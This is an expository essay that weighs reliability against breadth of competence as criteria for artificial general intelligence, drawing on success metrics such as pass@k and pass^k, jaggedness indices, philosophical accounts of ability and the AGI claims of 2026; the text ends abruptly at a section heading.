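# Reliability versus breadth of competence as criteria for artificial general intelligence

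## What reliability and breadth mean, and how each is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its newest model might have reached it. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, no agreed test could settle such a claim. People who argue over it often agree on what the systems do but disagree on whether AGI should mean doing many kinds of task, doing them dependably, or both.

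The term "artificial general intelligence" seems to have two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, to mean systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that a few years later he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". He thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

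Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the word "general" caught on among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess. So it began as a term about breadth. Gubrud's version also hints at reliability, since a machine that replaces people in running a mine or a factory presumably has to work most of the time, but he set no success rate.

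### Breadth, capability and reliability

Breadth is the range of distinct tasks or domains in which a system can succeed. It is a matter of degree, and Goertzel calls "general" a problematic word because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. Breadth is also separate from level of skill. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Breadth can be measured by counting how many tasks on a list a system can do, or by finding where its ability is lowest. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats generality as a floor of ability, above which particular skills rise as spikes.

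Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions. Reliability is how dependably it succeeds at what it can do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take the idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, and break it into four parts:

- consistency: the system gives the same result when someone runs it again under the same conditions;
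- robustness: it keeps working when conditions depart from the normal;
- predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed;
- safety: when it does fail, the damage stays within bounds.

They hold that all four are independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable at the tasks it can do.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

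The commonest measure of an AI system is its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Write p for the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. If attempts are independent, two further quantities follow for k attempts:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all of them do.

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k approaches 0%, unless p is 0 or 1.

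Researchers developed pass@k for programs that write code, and *PythonSaga* (2024) traces it to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. It suits that job well because automatic tests can pick the one working program out of a hundred, and the other ninety-nine waste only computing time. A customer-service agent gets one attempt with each customer, and nobody can throw away the bad attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for that kind of work.

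Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | about 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

A benchmark that reports only average scores can rate two agents equally even when one is broader and the other is more reliable. For example, agent A might fail about ten of a hundred tasks each day, but a different ten each time, while agent B fails the same ten every day. A is broader because it can do every task, but B is more reliable because it always succeeds at the tasks it can do.

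A and B need different remedies. When the output can be checked, a second attempt raises A's success rate from 90% to 99% but doesn't help B. Without a check, A could fail on any task, while B is a risk only until its users learn which ten tasks to give to someone else.

A and B are the two extremes. Any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks. Pass^k therefore cannot be calculated from the average alone. Raising B's 90% average to the eighth power gives 43%, but its actual pass^8 is 90%. Pass^k has to be calculated for each task first and then averaged across tasks.

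GPT-4o's results on τ-bench fall between those of agents A and B. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy while it reads and changes a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the required information. When a task is repeated, only the course of the conversation changes. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With the same 61% success rate, an agent like A would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, and one like B would have had 61%. GPT-4o therefore did some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. The figures date from 2024 and are useful here only for this pattern. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is slightly generous,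 because an agent can reach the right database state while skipping a confirmation that the policy requires.

Applying these formulas directly to the observed success rate gives biased estimates when there are few trials. If an agent with a true success rate of 90% tries a task ten times, and the evaluator raises the observed rate to the eighth power, the result averages about 55% over many such experiments, while the true pass^8 is 43%. The same shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out. Both errors make the gap between pass@k and pass^k look smaller than it is. With c successes in n trials, the standard correction estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For nine successes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or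 20%, which may seem low for a single experiment, but the method is correct on average.

Another problem with pass^k is that a system can score low either because it is erratic or because there are many tasks it can never do. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of the same customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates these two causes by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. On that ratio A gets 0.48 and B gets 1. One of Rabanser and colleagues' twelve metrics measures only whether an agent's outcomes on a task agree with each other. It averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, which gives 0.64 for A and 1 for B. An agent that failed every task on every attempt would also get 1. Consistency alone therefore cannot be a sensible criterion for AGI, and people who make reliability the criterion must mean dependable success.

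### Three things people call unreliability

Complaints that AI is unreliable run together at least three different faults.

One is variation across attempts at the same task, which is agent A's problem. The system gets the answer right once, then gets it wrong when asked again. This is the plainest form of unreliability, and pass^k measures it directly.

Another is jaggedness, meaning very uneven ability across tasks, with failures at things people find easy. The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first posted in 2023), a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* puts the gain at up to 40% for tasks within the AI's abilities, and the average loss at 19 percentage points for a task beyond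 them. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers.

Morris and colleagues measure a model's jaggedness by comparing it with people. No person is equally good at everything, so they count a model as smooth if it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the human population. They score a model on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average, cap extreme scores, and use the spread of the results as a jaggedness index. They illustrate the method with only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, for an index of 0.91. A low index doesn't prove breadth, because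 a system equally far below the human average on every task would have an index of zero.

Of the three faults, only jaggedness is a lack of breadth. Agent B is jagged but perfectly consistent, since there are tasks it cannot do however often it tries. People understandably call this unreliability, because someone who gives B a task without knowing where its gaps lie will meet a failure one time in ten, without warning, just as with A. Gans builds an economic model of this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), in which errors are local and hard to foresee, so an AI model can be very good on average and still awkward to use. If B could identify the tasks it cannot do, most of this inconvenience would disappear even though the gaps remained.

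Writers also stretch "jagged" to cover other patterns. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models do worse on certain benchmarks, where more reasoning lowers accuracy, and where performance collapses as problems get harder. The collapse is arguably also a limit of breadth. The other two concern how performance changes with model size and the amount of reasoning, and they relate to breadth only indirectly.

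The remaining fault is failure when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues test for it by breaking a tool the agent depends on, reordering the fields in a database reply, or rewording a request from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". They then divide the success rate under the new conditions by the original one. An agent that handles one wording but not the other is unreliable, since anyone would say the task was the same, while an agent that handles shop returns but not flight bookings is narrow. There is no sharp line between the two faults. If an agent serves customers well in English but badly in a Southeast Asian language, that could be fragility or a missing skill. Rabanser and colleagues count translation among the rewordings a robust agent should handle, but someone who treats each language as a separate domain would count the same failure against breadth. The classification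 depends on what one calls a single task, which can't be settled by measurement.

### The choices inside every definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which covers a different set of tasks from a psychologist's inventory of mental abilities.

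A definition also has to specify which people the system is compared with. The average adult and the practising expert are very different standards, and Morris and colleagues allow for either. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point.

Definitions often leave out the success rate required for a task to count, and the choice of rate can reverse a ranking of agents by breadth. Suppose a task is within an agent's range if the agent completes it at least 90% of the time. Agent A then covers every task and agent B covers 90% of them. At a threshold of 99%, A covers none and B still covers 90%. Counting the tasks an agent can do always requires some threshold, stated or not, so breadth and reliability are less independent than the two words suggest.

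The last choice is whether to measure best or typical performance. Best performance might mean one success in many attempts, with expert-written instructions and a good harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries). Typical performance is what an ordinary user gets on the first try. Morris and colleagues note that tools could substantially change the scores of both models and people, so anyone comparing them has to state which tools each may use.

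Different answers to these questions lead to four positions. Some people define AGI by breadth and would apply the term to a system that can do most of the mental tasks people can do, even if it sometimes fails. Others define it by reliability and would not apply the term until a system is dependable enough for people to leave the work to it. A third group requires both, specifying a range of tasks and a standard of performance that the system must meet across that range. A fourth group rejects any single threshold, arguing that a system's abilities are too uneven for one cutoff to be meaningful.

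## The case for defining AGI by breadth

People who define AGI by breadth emphasize the word "general", and they count a mistake against a system only when it reveals a kind of work the system cannot do. They draw on the contrast with narrow AI, a remark Alan Turing made in 1947, the errors people make, and the difference between having an ability and exercising it successfully.

### The contrast with narrow AI

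Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made an early case for defining AGI by breadth in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compare that year's language models with older systems that each did one job: MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections, SYSTRAN translated and Deep Blue played chess. In their view, even a system trained on several tasks is narrow if engineers chose all the tasks in advance. A language model can attempt tasks its designers never thought of, because a user can describe a new task in words or give a few examples. They consider this ability, called in-context learning, especially important. They also cite the range of topics, tasks, languages and media that the models handle.

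In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig concede that the language models they call AGI invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compare these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though later computers are far faster and more reliable. In their view, fixing every flaw in a language model, including the flaws people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

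The analogy with ENIAC helps explain what "general" means but is less helpful for judging whether a language model is general. Engineers could tell from ENIAC's design that it was general, since it could follow loops and conditional instructions. A breakdown interrupted a calculation without casting doubt on what the machine could compute. Nobody can tell from a language model's design which tasks it will manage. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that neural networks can learn to approximate any computable function, but this describes what networks could be trained to do and is little evidence of what a particular model can do. The evidence that a model is general consists almost entirely of its successes, so its failures are relevant to whether it is general in a way that ENIAC's breakdowns were not.

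### Turing on infallible machines

Turing made his remark in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*. Estrada (2018) reprints the passage in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* and complains that scholars regularly overlook it.

Turing was answering an objection from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no mechanical test can sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. The objector says that a human mathematician would look for new methods and eventually reach a decision, and that people can therefore do something machines cannot.

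Turing replied that an engineer could let the machine occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. He argued that a human mathematician would also make mistakes while trying out new methods, and that people would give him another chance but probably not the machine. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

Turing continued to hold that an intelligent machine could make mistakes. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a later text in which he wrote that the argument from Gödel's theorem works only if the machine must never err, and that this "is not a requirement for intelligence". The sample conversation in Turing (1950) gives 105621 as the answer to an addition whose correct sum is 105721. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) quotes his remark that learned processes cannot give completely certain results, because otherwise they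 could not be unlearned. Today's language models get their abilities by learning, so the remark applies to them more directly than to the computers of his own time.

Estrada reads the 1947 passage as a protest against judging machines more harshly than people at the same task. He adds that showing this standard to be unfair doesn't show that a machine can think. Turing's argument removes one reason for refusing to call a machine intelligent, but it doesn't establish how often a machine can be wrong and still count as intelligent.

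Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, give a mathematical result related to Turing's remark. They consider collections of basic arithmetic problems, each with many equivalent wordings. If every problem has one fixed wording, there is a specialised program that answers them all correctly. But a program that accepts every wording and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

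The theorem gives only limited support for tolerating errors. Infinitely many errors among infinitely many questions could still be one error in a trillion, so the theorem doesn't justify the error rate of any actual system. It also applies only to programs that always answer. Bastounis and colleagues prove that a program allowed to say "I don't know" can accept every wording and never give a wrong answer. Turing accepted errors in place of silence to defend the machine's intelligence, but someone who has to act on the answers might well prefer silence.

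### Parity with people

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models already are AGI. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that their case starts from the premise that individual people have general intelligence. No person knows everything, and few are perfect even in their own specialty, so general intelligence can't require either.

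What it does require, they say, is breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains. They propose three levels of evidence:

- basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test;
- expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields;
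- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans. An experiment by another group at the same university supports the claim about the conversational level. The group found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Chen and colleagues argue that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) don't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories and cognitive biases and still count as intelligent. They attribute the demand for perfect reliability to industry leaders who judge AI by its profitability.

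These arguments defeat the demand for perfection, but not the demand that a system be about as dependable as a competent person. The appeal to parity rather invites that second demand, because if people are the standard, it matters how often they err on the same tasks and what kinds of errors they make. One reader of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. The reader offered no measurements, and "completely" is probably too strong, but a worker who knows when to ask for help is more useful than one who errs equally often and doesn't know when to ask.

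In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A computer that looked up its replies in a table covering every possible typed message could do any task a person can do through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that it matters how a system produces its answers. Agüera y Arcas takes nearly the opposite view in a later book where, according to Poggio Lab, he identifies intelligence with prediction, whatever physical system does it. Their dispute doesn't help in choosing between breadth and reliability, because a computer with a perfect table would have every ability on the list and never make a mistake. If Maudlin is right, neither criterion is enough.

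Daniel Story's objection is more damaging to the breadth criterion. Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues dismiss the requirement as human-centred, but Story points out that their own definition is human-centred too. Their better reply is that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost almost all movement without becoming less intelligent. Still, anyone who defines AGI by the human range of tasks needs a principled way to decide which tasks to exclude, or the range will shrink to whatever current systems can do.

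### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that knowledge. Linguists don't conclude that people have forgotten their grammar when they stumble over words or lose track of long sentences. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applies the distinction to AI. Machine-learning systems approach human accuracy in many domains but fail in strange ways, and Firestone asks when such failures reveal a deep difference in underlying capacities and when they are superficial.

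Most adults cannot multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper. They know how to multiply but lack room in working memory. By the same reasoning, if a model gets a product wrong when it must answer at once and right when it can write out the steps, the failure is a poor guide to what it can do. Critics often forget how much help people need. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the habit of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence "anthropofabulation".

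Chomsky himself did not excuse language models' failures in this way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote him as attributing "ineradicable defects" to the models. The distinction between competence and performance can also be abused, because a defender could blame every failure on performance. To prevent this, the defender should have to identify what is obstructing the system and show that the failures stop once it is removed. If rewording the question, allowing more time and supplying tools all make no difference, the system most likely lacks the ability.

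Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* summarises a different problem, raised by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably infer that they can do many others, because human abilities tend to occur together. A machine's abilities need not, so the same performance is weaker evidence of general competence. For example, a person who can explain a legal case can almost certainly follow a simple story, but one would have to check whether a machine that explains the case can do so too.

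How often a system can fail and still count as competent depends on how easily it could succeed without the ability, so no single percentage works for every task. The product of two five-digit numbers has nine or ten digits, so a guess is almost certain to be wrong. A system that gets even one in ten of these products right, on problems it has not seen before, must have some grasp of multiplication, though not a dependable one. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right half the time, so a score of 60% may be very little evidence of ability.

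Repeated attempts can also make competence look greater than it is. A program that guesses a four-digit code at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each try. Its pass@50,000 is over 99%, even though it has no information about the code. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only if k is small compared with the number of random guesses typically needed to succeed.

Given this distinction, a breadth criterion is lenient about erratic behaviour but fairly strict about jaggedness. Agent A from the earlier example can do every task, though not every time, so there is little doubt about its competence, and someone who cares only about breadth can overlook its errors. Agent B always fails certain tasks, and these don't count towards its breadth unless it can do them under different conditions.

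### The arrival claims of 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accepts jaggedness in AGI as long as its weakest abilities are good enough. Some months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, R&D World reported that he put himself "70 to 80%" of the way to saying AGI had arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it was "still going to be jagged" but would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. His view is close to Morris and colleagues' idea of generality as a floor, though he gave no success rate for that floor.

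Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*). According to R&D World, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One such success would be evidence of capability but a poor test of breadth, so his claim gives little support to defining AGI by breadth.

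OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Brockman said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Texas, and his post also praised the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra (The Next Web, 2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

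AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) is a more useful assessment. The society notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compares Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, a test in which a robot must make coffee, and one based on doing paid human jobs.

The scores it collects, most of them reported by OpenAI, are very uneven:

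| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker ability. OSWorld is the most relevant to Brockman's floor because it tests computer use. The 72.6% would trouble a defender of breadth only if Astra's failures, like agent B's, were on tasks it can never do.

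The comparison is also incomplete, because the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot account for. The society also warns against giving Astra too much credit for OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. This matters for judging breadth because abilities spread over several systems don't make any one of them general.

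Astra also scored highly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, though the margin depends heavily on the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only part of intelligence, and that he fully expected someone to find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh's objection is about breadth, so one can accept Brockman's criterion and still think Brockman is wrong about Astra.

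The critics' tests can also be too hard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten varied tasks, and they would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. If few people could do a task, failing it is weak evidence that a system lacks human breadth.

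### Whether benchmark range is real generality

Marcus had been making a related case since 2023, when he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). Marcus and Davis accused them of lowering the standard for AGI, above all on reliability, and disputed that language models are as broad as their benchmark results suggest.

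Marcus and Davis compare language models to the World Wide Web, which began as a way to share scientific papers and turned out to be useful for shopping, but isn't AGI. The comparison is weak because people do the buying and selling on the Web, whereas a language model writes the translation or the program itself. Marcus and Davis also argue that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything. That doesn't follow, since people have general intelligence and still use calculators.

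Their point about examinations is much stronger. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had seen in training, so its good results might have reflected practice on that kind of question. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig largely agree, writing that a person who passes a professional exam can usually do related work too, while a model may be tuned to the exact questions on the test. They also say that the models of 2023 were not qualified lawyers or doctors. Brooks's objection applies to exams too, since a model could do well on a hundred benchmarks and still be weak at the many tasks they don't cover.

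The failures Marcus and Davis listed, such as errors in five-digit multiplication and illegal chess moves, were those of 2023 models, but their argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on these examples. Answering it requires testing the system on tasks it has not trained for, preferably chosen by someone who doesn't want it to pass.

### Whether people are general

Other critics object to using humans as the yardstick for generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human generality is an illusion. They consider the usual reasoning circular because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it.

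One argument is that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival, so walking seems simple to us only because we evolved to do it. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Magnus Carlsen to answer the objection that people are general because they can learn anything, even if no one person learns everything. Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but programs that are not particularly hard to write play far better than he does. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that even the best human specialisation can fall well short of what is possible.

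Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted in the Daily Nous discussion that Turing proved one machine can carry out any computation that another can, but that this universal machine generally does it much more slowly. His remark supports Goldfeder and colleagues if intelligence includes acting well in the time available, because being able to compute something eventually is then not enough.

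Chen and colleagues acknowledge the view that nobody has general intelligence and set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They could also have replied that "general" rarely means "unlimited" in ordinary English. A general practitioner can't treat every disease, but is general compared with a cardiologist. People are general in the same sense compared with MYCIN or Deep Blue, and an AI system could be too. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing over a word, and reply that a field should name its final goal accurately. That is a fair reason to want a better name, but it doesn't make human-like breadth less real or measurable.

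Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they object to using the range of human abilities as the threshold for AGI. A system could lack several ordinary human abilities and still do a great deal of valuable work that no person can do, and it is hard to see why it should have to fill those gaps first. They would judge systems by how quickly each one learns new tasks. But defenders of breadth cannot easily give up the human range, because their argument for forgiving a machine's errors depends on comparing it with people.

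## The case for defining AGI by reliability

Those who define AGI by reliability think that a system nobody can depend on to do a task isn't able to do it, however impressive its occasional successes. People can have an ability and still fail when they use it, but supporters of the reliability criterion think this excuses fewer of an AI system's errors than defenders of breadth claim. They have a philosophical argument about what an ability is and a practical argument about what it takes to replace a worker.

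### What it takes to be able to do something

The philosopher Anthony Kenny held that a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime doesn't have the ability to hit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt but presumably had the ability to make it. A single success or failure therefore doesn't establish whether someone has an ability, which suggests that ability depends on how often they would succeed.

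On Romy Jaster's "success view", in simplified form, a person has an ability if and only if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Ernest Sosa similarly treats a competence as a disposition to succeed. *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences* (Gómez Alonso, 2021) describes three parts of a complete competence in Sosa's sense: the innermost competence (the seat), the agent's overall inner condition (the shape) and the external circumstances (the situation). A skilled driver has the seat, but lacks the shape when drunk and the situation when the road is icy.

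Sosa's three parts help sort an AI system's failures. If an agent cannot book a flight because the airline's website is down, the cause is the situation. If it fails one time in four with the same request, the same tools and a working website, the cause is probably the agent itself. On Jaster's view, such failures count directly against the agent having the ability.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples is a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but can still teach others. Many people would say that she knows how to ski but can't. Chomsky's competence was a kind of knowledge, so a defender of breadth who appeals to that concept may show only that a model knows how to do a task, and an employer also needs to know whether the model can do it.

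Kenny also observed that, without looking, he could pick a card that was either red or black from a pack on request, but not a red one. Someone who draws blindly ten times, returning the card each time, will get at least one red card 99.9% of the time. That is a nearly perfect pass@10, but the person still cannot pick a red card on request. If a friend looks at each card and keeps the first red one, the two of them together can reliably supply red cards. A model whose user picks out its good answers is in much the same position, because the ability belongs partly to the user.

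AI researchers disagree about the same point when they define capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) treats a question as within a model's capability if a correct answer is among its likely outputs, with a cutoff as low as one success in a hundred or even a thousand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a success rate further above zero to exclude "lucky guesses". *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example of a model that solves nine of ten tasks on some of its four attempts, but none on all four. The paper still counts the model as able to do all nine. On Jaster's view, whether the model can do a task would depend on whether it succeeded on three of the four attempts or only one.

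The philosophical argument has a gap because nobody has said what proportion is "sufficiently high". The encyclopedia lists hitting a Major League fastball as a rare and notable ability, yet even excellent batters get a hit in only about three of every ten at-bats. A 30% success rate is enough for a task that hard, but far too low for writing one's own name.

Defenders of breadth can also use dispositional accounts. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although the packing would stop it from breaking, and they can say that a poor harness hides a model's abilities in the same way. Barbara Vetter argues in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that the dispositional account is inadequate. Her own theory treats abilities as potentialities, and a single lucky success is enough to show a potentiality, so she has to explain Kenny's darts player in some other way. The argument from ability gives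 good grounds for demanding more than an occasional success, but not for demanding 99.9% reliability.

### Working without a checker

The practical argument can yield a specific reliability threshold, at least for a particular job. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking an AI model's attempt takes ten minutes, and an unnoticed error takes 100 hours to fix. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, unchecked work leads to an average of one hour of repairs per job, so the ten-minute check saves time. At 99.9%, the average falls to six minutes and the check takes more time than it saves. The break-even point is about 99.8%, assuming that the checker catches every error and redoes the failed jobs. An improvement of less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, can therefore turn the model from an assistant whose work a person must check into one that can work alone.

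Karpathy made a practical case for reliability in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He still uses the definition of AGI he remembers from OpenAI's early years, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. Covering any such task requires breadth, but matching human performance also requires reliability, because people who do a job for a living usually get it right. Karpathy suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern, and said that people don't give agents such work today because the agents "just don't work".

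Some of the faults he listed are missing abilities, such as operating a computer or remembering what someone has said. His remark about computers is also out of date, given Astra's results on computer use less than a year later. The part of his argument about reliability comes from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022.

Karpathy calls the process of making a system more reliable a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine. The second nine is 99% and the third is 99.9%. He says that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

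| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures removed by the latest nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | |
| 99% | 10 | 90 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 9 |

By Karpathy's reckoning, each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but the third removes only a tenth as many failures as the second. A success rate is therefore a misleading guide to how close a product is to completion. If a job requires 99.999% reliability, a system at 90% has only one of the five nines, and four-fifths of the work remains by his reckoning, even though the system looks nearly finished. Karpathy recalls a faultless ride in an early Waymo car around 2014 that made him think self-driving was very close. It then took a long time, and he thinks it still isn't finished.

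The rule is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Karpathy was drawing on his experience with one technology, and he was unsure whether his years at Tesla had produced two nines or three. He gave no measurements showing that each nine takes the same amount of work, and the pattern may not hold for language models. Even if it does, each nine could take less time as companies add more people and computing power.

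Patel objected that much of the effort in self-driving went into basic perception and coping with unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving at traffic, and that language models already have some of that common sense. He suggested that moving a model into a new occupation might be like moving a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced because he thought language models were still fallible and full of gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and spread than anything physical.

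He also accepted that mistakes in many jobs don't have the serious consequences that slowed self-driving. He counted serious software engineering among the jobs where they do, since a single mistake can leak millions of people's personal details, but he did not include casual programming. In the cost example above, if an unnoticed error took only an hour to fix, checking would not be worthwhile at any success rate.

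An AI system may not have to do a whole job to replace workers, either. Karpathy expects an "autonomy slider", where AI systems in a call centre, for instance, might handle 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, each supervising five AIs. This would work with agent B if someone could recognise in advance the calls it always fails, but it would not work with agent A. The employer can therefore tolerate a fairly narrow AI, but still needs it to be reliable on the calls it handles.

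### Hassabis on consistency

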